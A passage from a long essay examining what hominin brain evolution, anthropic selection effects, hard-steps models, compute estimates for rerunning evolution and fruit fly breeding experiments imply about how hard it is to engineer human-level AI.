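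A more serious challenge is the claim that selection did not favour larger brains at all. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model in which brains triple in size without direct selection on brain size. Selection acts on fertility, and brain size rises because it becomes genetically linked to the number of mature egg follicles late in development. This link forms if individuals live in a challenging environment and, apparently, in a culture that accumulates knowledge. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, report that the model ends at realistic adult brain and body sizes for six species of *Homo*. However, they had chosen some of its settings to produce those sizes, and some of the routes to them are implausible. For example, the brain mass of the simulated *Homo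 habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams. Even in this model, bigger brains hold more skills, and skills bring in more food. The model therefore challenges Yudkowsky's account of why brains grew, but it does not imply that intelligence was useless.

Fossil researchers also disagree about how steadily selection acted. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, 2026) compared six models of change using 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls. For the main change in braincase shape on the way to *Homo sapiens*, random change received 96% of the statistical support and steady directional selection under 4%. But the method penalises more complex models, the study compared only eight groups of skulls, and it measured only the outside of the skull. The results therefore do not rule out short bursts of selection, which would fit Gingerich's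 alternating phases.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls and found that brains grew within species, and grew faster in later species. Tattersall and colleagues think most increases came when new species appeared. The disagreement affects Yudkowsky's argument, which is about competition between genes within a population. As *Through Time and Across Traits* notes, average brain size can also rise because large-brained lineages outlast small-brained ones, even if brain size stays the same within each lineage.

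The recent shrinkage is a problem for the argument if the argument is meant to cover the last few thousand years. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, brains should shrink when they become more efficient and extra thinking is no longer worthwhile. Tattersall and colleagues propose something similar, that symbolic thinking, which came with language, gave better results with less brain tissue. Yudkowsky accepts that returns may have levelled off recently, but he distinguishes how much extra thinking a bigger brain provides from how many more children that thinking leads to. John von Neumann, the mathematician he uses as an example of extreme human ability, had one child. If only the reproductive benefit levelled off, an AI developer has no reason to expect the gains in thinking to level off too. Difficult births may also have limited head size, although some Neanderthals had brains of over 1,700 ml,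 so most living people are not at that limit.

### Whether each mutation kept its value

Mutations with only a slight advantage rarely spread, so Yudkowsky argues that if improvements to the brain had come to bring only tiny benefits, brain evolution would have nearly stopped. Since it continued, he concludes that the benefit of each successful mutation cannot have become negligible.

The benefit in this argument is extra offspring, and a small gain in intelligence can sometimes bring many. If everyone prefers the cleverest available partner, someone only slightly cleverer than their rivals may have far more children. Yudkowsky accepts that such sexual selection would make evolution a poorer guide to engineering, since being slightly better than another machine at a scientific problem brings no disproportionate benefit.

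Yudkowsky's argument rules out a collapse in the value of the mutations that spread one by one, but it doesn't show how long each useful mutation took to appear. Useful mutations could still have become much rarer. In the 100-bit search described earlier, every corrected bit is worth one point, but the last correction takes about fifty times as many trials as the first. Returns to search can therefore fall steeply even when each success is worth the same. The argument also doesn't cover traits that change because many genes shift slightly in frequency at the same time, without any single mutation spreading through the whole population.

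The pace of change is better evidence about whether selection for intelligence had falling returns. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that his comparison of the steps from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* rests on arbitrarily chosen fossils, so he relies more on brain size and tools, which seem to him to have improved steadily or at an increasing rate. But selection on brains probably grew stronger over the same period. Competition between people depends much more on brains than fights between scorpions, which depend heavily on armour. If selection was stronger in later species, brains and tools could have improved steadily even if the same amount of selection produced smaller gains.

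Yudkowsky replies that so much selection would imply a very large cognitive gap between humans and chimpanzees, so the selection would have achieved a lot. Stronger selection can also speed up evolution only to a limited extent. If gene B helps only animals that already have gene A, selection cannot do much to spread B until A is common. He thinks this explains why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains after a few hundred thousand generations.

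He also argues that if returns diminished strongly, other species should have nearly caught up with the leader. Only one species dominates by intelligence, whereas millions are poisonous and none of them dominates the rest. This is weak evidence, because humans did have close rivals such as Neanderthals, who had brains as large as ours and survived until about 40,000 years ago. Tattersall and colleagues credit the planning ability of *Homo sapiens* with eliminating its competitors. If they are right, our present lead is partly a result of that elimination.

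### Why engineers might find the climb easier

Yudkowsky finally applies the record to engineers, who can look ahead, unlike evolution. His example is the freely turning wheel. Evolution almost never produces one larger than the wheel in ATP synthase, a molecule that cells use to store energy, because a half-finished wheel is of little use to an animal. He therefore expects each stage to be no harder for engineers than it was for evolution, even though evolution has a head start of hundreds of millions of years.

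He imagines engineers taking eighty years to build an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they then needed another ninety years to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took far longer over the first stage than the second. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture, and he calls human intelligence "the icing on top of the cake that is chimpanzee intelligence".

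Yudkowsky recognises, however, that an upper limit on difficulty doesn't determine the shape of the curve beneath it. The early stages might be vastly easier for engineers than for evolution, and the last one only a little easier. He considers this unlikely because he sees no evidence for it in the record. But the final stage may have been short for evolution because it started with an ape's brain, which AI developers don't. Chess programs overtook the best human players without passing through anything like an ape's intelligence. In landscape terms, two designs that score equally well on some tasks can have completely different neighbours. The argument is therefore much stronger for copying a brain than for improving a different kind of machine.

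### How much of the human lead is culture

Humans have travelled to the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but no human could have done it alone. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees, and they pass on what they learn. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans succeed mainly because they have accumulated techniques that no individual could have worked out. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills died in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well, probably in part because the explorers ate a fern called nardoo without the full preparation that makes it safe.

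In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. On problems about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. The result supports the view that people are born especially good at learning from others. It is weaker evidence about adults, whose reasoning develops for many more years with constant help from culture.

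Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, roughly estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers and every 1,000 years among farmers, and that the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Brains did not grow when farming, and later industry, sped up growth. Hanson therefore doubts that a better basic design would let one AI quickly get far ahead of everyone else, and he expects most ability to come from accumulating many pieces of knowledge.

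The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals once culture began to preserve what individuals learned. AI developers already keep trained networks and train new ones on human writing, so Pope sees no reason to expect a second jump of the same kind.

Yudkowsky anticipated much of this. He doubts that chimpanzees would understand linear algebra in a million years, even if they could transfer skills directly between their brains. Human communication may also fall far short of what is possible, since a person needs years to teach a skill that an AI could copy in full. He grants that the first small amount of sharing may bring most of the benefit. In his example, a thousand individuals who share 1% of what they know might outdo a hundred million who share nothing, while complete sharing adds comparatively little. He responds that the printing press came long after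 speech and writing, yet the growth that followed it seems to have been greater than the growth that followed either of them.

Culture explains the difference in achievements very well, but it can't explain the whole difference in minds. People have raised apes in human homes and taught them signs, but none has learned to read a book or do algebra. No one can divide the credit between brains and culture, because each contributes much more when combined with the other. The progress from stone tools to spacecraft therefore greatly exaggerates how much evolution improved the individual brain, which is the improvement relevant to a search over AI designs.

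### Neuron counts, crows and octopuses

Researchers can measure brains more directly in living species than from fossil skulls. Herculano-Houzel dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension and counts the cell nuclei in samples. Her method gives about 86 billion neurons for a human brain, of which about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that is heavily involved in reasoning and planning. A chimpanzee's cortex has perhaps 6 or 7 billion. An African elephant's brain is three times as heavy as ours and has 257 billion neurons, but fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex.

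Herculano-Houzel describes the human brain as an enlarged primate brain. Primate neurons stay small as brains get bigger, so the number of neurons rises roughly in line with brain mass, while in rodents the neurons get larger. Volume is therefore a poor way to compare a human with an elephant, but more reasonable for comparing hominids. She also puts more weight on size than Yudkowsky, who thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in the algorithms. Neuron counts can't settle this because they don't measure wiring. They also don't reliably rank species by intelligence. Another team, using a different method, counted about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of a pilot whale, more than twice the human number.

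Crows are intelligent despite having small brains. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted about 1.2 billion neurons in the part that corresponds to the cortex, roughly as many as in the cortex of a capuchin monkey, whose brain is nearly four times as heavy. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, and ravens in one experiment set aside a tool they would need hours later. Much of this ability evolved separately in birds and mammals, which last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago.

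Octopuses are even more distantly related to us. Our last common ancestor was probably a small, simple, worm-like animal that lived over 550 million years ago. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms rather than its central brain. Octopuses can open jars, and some carry coconut shells to use as shelter. Most live for only a year or two and never learn from their parents, so culture explains little of what they do.

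Flexible problem-solving has therefore evolved in brains with very different plans, which is good evidence that more than one design can produce it. But neither crows nor octopuses have developed language or technology that improves over generations, so they are not a second example of a gain like the one from ape to human.

### Genes that enlarge the cortex

Some of the genetic changes that separate us from chimpanzees are small. The gene *ARHGAP11B*, for example, exists only in humans. According to *Shaping the Brain*, it arose about five million years ago when part of an older gene was duplicated. Marta Florio and colleagues later traced its effect on the cortex to a single-letter change in the copy's DNA.

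The gene ARHGAP11B increases the number of basal progenitors, cells that multiply in the fetal brain and produce neurons for the cortex. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports that adding the gene to chimpanzee brain organoids, small clumps of tissue grown from stem cells, doubled the number of these cells. Blocking the gene in human organoids reduced their number to the chimpanzee level. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* describes how the gene enlarged the neocortex and caused it to fold in marmosets, monkeys whose brains are normally smooth.

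The *NOTCH2NL* genes are another product of duplication. They keep progenitor cells dividing for longer before the cells turn into neurons. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* reports that removing the genes makes the cells mature early and yields fewer neurons. The genes lie in a stretch of chromosome 1 that is deleted in some people and duplicated in others. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that 72% of people with the deletion have an unusually small head and 42% of those with the duplication have an unusually large one. That stretch contains many other genes, so *NOTCH2NL* may not be the only cause.

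Small mutations can have such large effects because a genome controls how cells grow and divide rather than specifying each neuron. One extra round of division can double the number of cells descended from a progenitor, so a much larger cortex can be only one or two mutations away. A blind search can therefore enlarge a brain without having to find many new parts at once.

A larger cortex is not necessarily a better one. People with an extra copy of the chromosome 1 region often have developmental difficulties. *ARHGAP11B* appeared about three million years before the first rapid growth in Gingerich's series, so it can't have produced a human-sized brain alone. Other genetic changes affect how neurons connect. *Possible roles of deep cortical neurons and oligodendrocytes* explains that the human gene *SRGAP2C* increases the number of connection points on neurons and slows their maturation.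 *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?* lists 15 human-specific genes that are especially active in cortical progenitor cells, and describes 13 of them as little studied. No one yet knows how many such changes turned an ape's mind into a human one.

### The size of the gains and the missing rate

The record supports the claim that blind search produced a large gain. Within about seven million years, and without adding a major brain region, it turned an ape-like mind into one that can learn mathematics and build on what others have learned. The record shows no sign of an upper limit on intelligence. Brains may have stopped growing because of food, childbirth or because larger brains no longer helped reproduction, and none of these limits thinking itself. But the record contains no example of a further gain, so it can't show that one is close.

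Most of the 3.2 million years of brain evolution that Gingerich studied went on changes that cancelled each other out and on long periods when brains hardly grew, so we can't estimate how long a computer search would take by dividing evolution's time by the computer's speed. Brain volume rose by about 13.3 standard deviations in 127,600 generations, or roughly 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. Gingerich infers that the typical change from one generation to the next was about 0.15 standard deviations, more than a thousand times as large. If every one of those changes had gone in the same direction, the whole increase would have taken fewer than 90 generations, or a little over 2,000 years, though no real population could have kept that up without running short of useful variation.

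We therefore can't treat the time evolution took as the time the search needed. The formula N/(r × e) requires the number of trials, but fossils don't show how many mutations underwent selection or how many of those affected intelligence. They also don't show how much more an engineer's trial is worth than one of evolution's.

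## Whether our own existence biases the record, and what evolution's search cost

Fossils have another weakness as evidence, which is that anyone who studies them must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Even if evolution produced human-level minds on only one life-bearing planet in a trillion, the scientists on that planet would find a series of skulls leading up to their own. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, asked what the record can show once we allow for this bias, and estimated how much computing power a rerun of evolution would take.

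### Two arguments from one success

Moravec and Chalmers argued that, since evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably do the same before long. Shulman and Bostrom find two separate arguments in this. The argument from problem difficulty is that evolution's success suggests workable designs for minds can't be very hard to find, whatever method engineers use. The more specific argument from evolutionary algorithms is that people could run simulated evolution on fast enough computers and get comparable results.

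Both arguments are about reaching human intelligence, not going beyond it as Good imagined. Both also assume that human intelligence was "non-hard" to evolve, meaning roughly that evolution would produce it fairly reliably on a planet like Earth. The argument from problem difficulty also needs the premise that if human intelligence was non-hard to evolve, it won't be extremely difficult to engineer. Shulman and Bostrom point out that support for this premise must come from outside biology. Someone with enough faith in engineers' ingenuity wouldn't need evolution in the argument. The argument from evolutionary algorithms instead needs a premise about computing power, which is easier to check.

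### Why success on Earth proves little by itself

Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compares intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. Suppose one theory implies that sonar evolves on 1% of the planets that have observers, and another that it evolves on all of them. Finding sonar on Earth multiplies the odds of the second theory over the first by 100. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because every planet with observers has it, however rarely it evolves. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

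The effect also applies to everything that intelligence required, possibly including nervous systems, complex cells and the layout of the solar system. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* notes that every intelligent species could look back on a long list of coincidences like ours. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the problem with an extreme hypothesis in which only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 produces human-level intelligence. We can't use our existence to refute it without an assumption about how to reason from the fact that we exist.

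### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers have proposed two main rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, such as all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that people should treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

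Suppose ten people wake up in numbered rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. Before seeing her room number, a person who follows SSA considers heads and tails equally likely. She then learns that she is in room 7. Her chance of being in that room was 1 in 10 if the coin landed heads and 1 in 1,000 if it landed tails, so she now considers heads 100 times as likely as tails. A person who follows SIA starts by considering tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that she is in room 7 shifts the odds towards heads by the same factor, so she ends up considering the two equally likely.

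Under SSA, our existence alone doesn't show whether intelligence evolves easily, because every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its planet either way. SIA strongly favours easy evolution, which would produce 10^1000 times as many observers like us as there would be under the extreme hypothesis. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the extreme hypothesis is false, even if all other evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one.

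Other observations weaken SIA's support for the view that intelligence evolves very easily. We evolved late in our planet's life and see no aliens, which would be odd if intelligence appeared quickly everywhere. Advanced civilisations might also run simulations that contain observers like us. Once such civilisations were common enough to use most of the available resources, there would be few additional observers if intelligence evolved even more often. SIA is therefore compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not vastly rarer.

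Many people distrust SIA because it settles a biological question with so little biological evidence. Under SIA, anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must also become certain that we live in one. Someone who rejects SIA has to look for features of Earth's history that the selection effect did not guarantee. Shulman does this by treating Earth as a random draw from all planets with civilisations, which amounts to ordinary conditioning on the fact that Earth has one.

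### Hard steps and the lockpicker

One such feature is timing. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that the time intelligence took to evolve is similar to the time Earth can support life. Shulman and Bostrom put these times at about 4 billion and 5.5 billion years. Evolution and the ageing of the Sun have no obvious connection, so the two times could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to live on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer than planets stay habitable, the few planets where it does evolve in time will tend to be late in their habitable period when it happens.

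Carter preferred the second explanation and inferred that evolution had passed at least one hard step, which he defines in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) as a step "against the odds within the allowed time".

Hanson explained the odd statistics of hard steps with a lockpicker who must open five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but the lockpicker has only one hour, and we hear only about successes. In Hanson's example of a success, the three slowest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, so we can't tell from the times which lock was hardest. A lock that takes 100 hours on average is almost equally likely to open in any minute of the hour, so if it opens in time, it opens about as early as a lock that takes a million years on average.

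Each hard lock takes roughly the same share of the hour on average, and roughly the same amount of time is left at the end. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) gives the formula for planets. If a planet stays habitable for a time T and completes all n hard steps, the expected time of step m is mT/(n + 1), and the expected time left after the last step is T/(n + 1). If Earth was habitable for 4.4 billion years before us and will remain so for another 1.1 billion, the best fit is n = 4.

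The same model limits how many hard steps there could have been. The chance of finishing n hard steps by time t grows as t^n. Among planets that finish, the share that do so in the first 80% of their habitable time is therefore 0.8^n. For seven steps this is 21%, which matches Hanson's figure. For 20 steps it is about 1%, and for 100 steps about two in ten billion. Evolution can't have depended on hundreds of extremely unlikely steps spread through Earth's history, because we would then almost certainly have appeared much closer to the end of the planet's habitable time.

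The limit depends on how long life has left. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, calculate that photosynthetic life could last another 1.8 billion years. With that figure, the best fit falls to between two and three steps, and the 21% for seven steps falls to 9%. But we can't infer from the timing how hard each step was, because a step with an expected wait of ten billion years would leave the same record as one with an expected wait of ten trillion.

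### From apes to humans in six million years

The human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago. Hard steps tend to be hundreds of millions of years apart, so two of them would almost never occur in so short a time. Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that at most one hard step occurred after the split, and Shulman thinks the same is probably true of the whole period since the first primates.

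"At most one" still allows the change from ape to human to have been a hard step, but the speed of the change counts against this. Suppose the change required an ape's brain, and apes like our common ancestor with chimpanzees were the first to have one. If the step was hard, the planets that completed it would do so at times spread roughly evenly over the remaining 1.1 billion years or so. Only about 0.5% of them would complete it within the first six million years, roughly the time our ancestors took. That speed fits far better with an ordinary evolutionary change that usually takes a few million years.

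Watson nevertheless counts the emergence of humans as a hard step. He sees no fundamental reason why a species capable of technology could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. In that case, such a species was possible long before apes existed, and it is unremarkable that one took 500 million of the roughly 1,600 million available years to appear. So the disagreement is about what had to exist before human intelligence became possible.

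Fossils show that hominid brains grew through many intermediate sizes, which fits the view that an ape's brain had to come first. But gradual growth could hide a sudden change in how brains worked. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a model in which an easily evolved part of the mind develops alongside a crude version of a second part. A much better version of the second part then appears by extreme luck, and ordinary selection improves the rest of the mind around it. Skulls would not show this replacement, so a hard step between apes and humans remains possible, though unlikely.

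### What evolved more than once

The selection effect guarantees only that observers' own ancestors became intelligent, so crows, elephants and octopuses are better evidence than our ancestors. Their problem-solving evolved separately from ours, so reaching that level from early nervous systems probably wasn't a hard step.

Shulman lists three ways to read this evidence. Human intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. There may be a hard step between clever animals and people. Or the common ancestor of all these animals may already have had, by extreme luck, a type of nervous system that later evolution could extend. Eyes show how a shared inheritance can help separate lineages. They evolved many times, but all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

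Birds and mammals may also share a later piece of luck, the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. If dinosaurs had kept both groups from evolving larger brains, the impact could have removed that obstacle for both at once. Crows and elephants would then be weaker evidence that larger brains evolve easily. The objection applies less clearly to octopuses, which live in the sea.

No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but that doesn't show that it is hard to evolve. The first species to reach it may take over the niche or eliminate its rivals, so most civilisations would find no other species at their level on their planet, even if that level were easy to reach.

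Neither timing nor convergence would reveal one kind of bad luck. Suppose most planets quickly evolve a nervous system that can never support human intelligence, and it then crowds out better types. Observers would arise only on the few planets that started with a suitable type, and to them evolution would seem to have gone smoothly. Engineers could get stuck in a similar way, though they can abandon a poor approach more easily than evolution can.

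### A history without hard steps

Researchers have since argued both for and against hard steps. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) analysed the dates of several major transitions, starting with very broad assumptions about how long each one takes. They concluded that the expected times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) proposed that there were no hard steps, and that life mostly had to wait for the environment to change.

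Their main example is oxygen. People need at least 53–59% of the present level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago. People could not have evolved during the first 91% of Earth's history, regardless of luck. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, though much less of it. Humans may therefore have appeared late because Earth was not suitable for them earlier.

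Mills and colleagues also question whether an event that seems to have happened only once must have been improbable. Other examples may have died out without a trace, or the first may have prevented a second by taking the available niche. For instance, biologists long thought that complex cells had turned photosynthetic bacteria into permanent internal parts only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. If that small group had lived and died a billion years earlier, we probably wouldn't know about it. All eight lists of hard steps that Mills and colleagues surveyed include human beings, but other animals also use tools, solve problems and learn from each other.

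Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved hard steps. Watson, who discusses their proposal, keeps the hard steps but adds delays after them, including about 500 million years between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the rise of oxygen in the air. Delays totalling 1.5 billion years reduce his best fit from four hard steps to between two and three. Observations of other planets could help decide the matter, because oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common if there are no hard steps and very rare if oxygen-producing photosynthesis was one.

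The dispute matters less for AI than for the search for aliens, because a programmer does not have to wait for oxygen or reinvent photosynthesis. Luck in the evolution of brains would matter much more, but both timing and convergence suggest that evolution needed little extreme luck after the first nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not severely weaken the argument from problem difficulty. SIA supports this conclusion strongly, and SSA perhaps moderately. The conclusion covers only the route to human intelligence, not any gain beyond it.

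### What a rerun of evolution would cost

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on computing power. Shulman and Bostrom base their estimate of the computation required on the number of neurons rather than the number of animals, because scoring a candidate mind plausibly requires letting it develop, learn and act. They assume that each of the 10^19 insects alive today has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, and multiply the total by ten to cover other animals. This gives 10^25 neurons, running for a billion years.

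To replay all this in one year, computers would have to run a billion times faster than life did. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, where an operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition. Their stated inputs support the upper figure but not the lower one.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Operations per second for a one-year replay | Total operations |
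|---|---|---|---|
| Most abstract | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Most detailed | 12 billion | 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

The lower figure should be 10^34, a thousand times the published 10^31. Reaching 10^31 would require a neuron model that used only one operation every 1,000 seconds. The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that the computation required was far out of reach. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer performed 10^16 operations per second, and everyday computers became ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, closing a gap of 18 orders of magnitude would take about 120 years.

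The total number of operations is easier to compare with the computation used to train an AI system, because it doesn't depend on how quickly the replay runs. The researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate, known as the evolution anchor, in a 2020 report on AI forecasting. She multiplied 10^25 operations per second across all animals by 10^16 seconds to get 10^41 operations, about a third of the corrected minimum.

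By comparison, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train its model Grok 4. This was among the largest published estimates for a training run, though companies may have carried out larger ones since. The replay in the table that needs the fewest operations would take 600 trillion times as many as Grok 4's training. Even a training run a thousand times larger than Grok 4's would be too small by a factor of about 600 billion.

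Replaying only the change from ape to human would take much less computation. Before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 100 billion neurons each. Simulating that many neurons for six million years takes about 2 × 10^32 operations with the most abstract model and 2 × 10^42 with the most detailed. With 25-year generations, the simulation would include at most a few trillion adults. That is a rough upper limit on the number of trials needed to get from ape to human, if the change did not depend on extreme luck. But the search would have to start with a working ape mind in a form that a program could vary.

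None of these totals includes simulating the animals' environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that simulating every neuron in history would not be enough to simulate evolution. Brains evolved because they helped animals find food, escape predators and compete with one another, so the simulation also needs an environment where animals can do these things.

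Shulman and Bostrom accept that simulating a world in exact physical detail would take an infeasible amount of computation, but they doubt that evolving intelligence requires such detail. Simple games or mathematical problems might select for reasoning better than nature did. Using robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate an environment, but each trial would run in real time, and the search might take millions of years. It is still unclear whether intelligence evolved on simple tasks would be general enough.

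### How much an engineer could save

Natural selection was a wasteful way to produce intelligence, because it favoured intelligence only where that helped reproduction. Much of the selection acted on other traits, such as immune defences and parasites' ways of evading them. In very dangerous places, animals often died before learning could benefit them.

An engineer could select directly for problem-solving, offer gradually harder tests, and change the search's settings when it got stuck. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and it has no way of using the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. A program can waste fewer trials by recording past failures and predicting which changes are worth testing.

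Some of the reductions in computation are easy to calculate. Testing a simulated insect for one hour instead of a month reduces computation by a factor of about 700. Under natural selection, most mutations with a 3% advantage disappear by chance, so keeping all of them gives another factor of about 17. But these reductions can't simply be multiplied if they overlap, and a shorter test may miss the abilities that matter most.

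Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the total saving in computation would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The next table gives the result for each case in multiples of Grok 4's estimated training compute.

| Saving | Cheapest replay, in Grok 4 training runs | Most detailed replay, in Grok 4 training runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^24 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 6 billion | 8 × 10^19 |
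| 10 orders of magnitude | 60,000 | 8 × 10^14 |
| 25 orders of magnitude | Far less than one | About one |

The saving assumed in Cotra's forecast is near the low end of these estimates. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, she assumed that better algorithms could reduce the evolution anchor by at most five orders of magnitude from its 2020 level. That would leave 10^36 operations, or about two billion Grok 4 training runs.

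The argument from evolutionary algorithms remains open because the uncertainty about how much computation they could save is larger than the gap those savings must close in the least demanding case. Saving 5 orders of magnitude would still leave a replay of evolution needing far too much computation, while saving 25 would make even the most detailed replay feasible. Shulman and Bostrom themselves doubted that the savings would be large enough. The selection effect could also increase the computation needed. If only one Earth-like planet in a million produces human-level intelligence, a simulated evolution would need about a million attempts on average, which adds six orders of magnitude to every figure in the table.

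## Breeding experiments and laboratory evolution

Unlike natural selection, a breeder can select for intelligence directly. In several experiments, biologists decided which animals would have descendants by testing how well they learned or by weighing their brains, then measured how later generations changed. This evidence is more direct than fossil evidence because the researchers know what they selected for, how many animals they tested, and how the selected animals compare with those they did not select.

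### Fruit flies that remember a bitter taste

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred fruit flies for their ability to remember which of two foods had tasted bad. In each generation, 150 flies from each of eight populations could lay their eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained quinine, which tastes bitter to flies but has no smell. The researchers then replaced both jellies with clean ones, and replaced them again three hours later. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter, so flies that still avoided the other fruit left more offspring. The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for orange or pineapple gave no lasting advantage. Eight control populations went through the same procedure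 without quinine.

At first, the flies showed no sign of learning in this test. From generation 15 onwards, the selected flies chose the right fruit more often than the controls. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, estimates that by generation 23 the selected flies' better learning gave them a 15% reproductive advantage under these breeding rules. A generation lasted two weeks, so 23 generations took less than a year. Most of the change came within the first 20 generations, which totalled about 3,000 adults per population.

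The selected flies learned faster and remembered for longer. They changed their behaviour after a single 45-minute lesson, while the controls needed 135 to 225 minutes of training. Three hours after a longer course of training, only the selected flies still showed an effect. But selection had not raised the level that long training could reach. After 315 minutes, both groups avoided the bitter fruit equally well.

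The improvement also carried over to other tasks. The selected flies did better with apple and tomato jellies, which their ancestors had never encountered. Kawecki reports in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that they were also better at linking an odour with violent shaking and remembered the link better 24 hours later. So selection on one narrow task improved a somewhat more general ability, at least for learning what to avoid.

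Other attempts have had mixed results. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection* reports that wasps selected for learning to link a colour with a place to lay eggs improved within ten generations in all four lines. But Kawecki mentions a fly experiment in which learning about odour and shaking did not respond to selection. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* describes another failure, in which selection changed how the flies climbed rather than how well they learned.

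### The source of quick gains, and their cost

These gains came quickly because wild populations already contained useful genetic variants. The 2,000 flies that founded Mery and Kawecki's stock came from the wild, and selection mostly had to combine variants that some of them already carried. Evolution had produced those variants before the experiment began, so the 3,000 adults per population are a poor estimate of N, the number of trials in the earlier formula. An AI developer has a comparable supply of variants only if the search starts with many different designs that already work.

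A population's genetic variation can also run out. The selected flies responded to training no better at generation 46 than at generation 23. Mery suspects that the populations had lost genetic variation, partly because an insecticide accident at generation 27 shrank some of them, in one case to about 20 adults.

One likely reason wild flies had not already become better learners is that learning ability trades off against survival. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, made larvae from fast-learning and control populations compete for scarce food with a white-eyed strain. By Kawecki's account, control larvae made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, and fast-learning larvae only about 55% in theirs. Fast-learning females also had lives 15% shorter than those of the controls. Conversely, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in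 *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young.

This supports the third step of the inference from evolution, that present minds still have room for improvement. Natural selection stops improving learning when further improvement would reduce reproduction overall, even if that improvement would be easy to achieve. A developer might accept drawbacks that would be disastrous for a wild fly, such as higher energy use. But the experiment shows room for improvement only in flies, and only in how fast they learn and how long they remember.

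Kawecki's group also found that learning during a fly's life can help or hinder the outer search over genes. They bred some populations only from eggs laid on orange and others only from eggs laid on pineapple. In some populations, they first taught the flies that the other fruit was bitter. The lessons slowed the evolution of an inborn preference for orange but sped it up for pineapple. Kawecki tentatively suggests that because the flies already leaned towards orange, the lessons helped those with a weak preference catch up with those with a strong one, which left less difference for selection to act on. The flies leaned away from pineapple, and he suggests that those that disliked it most rarely tried it and so learned little, which left more difference between them and the rest.

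### Guppies with larger brains

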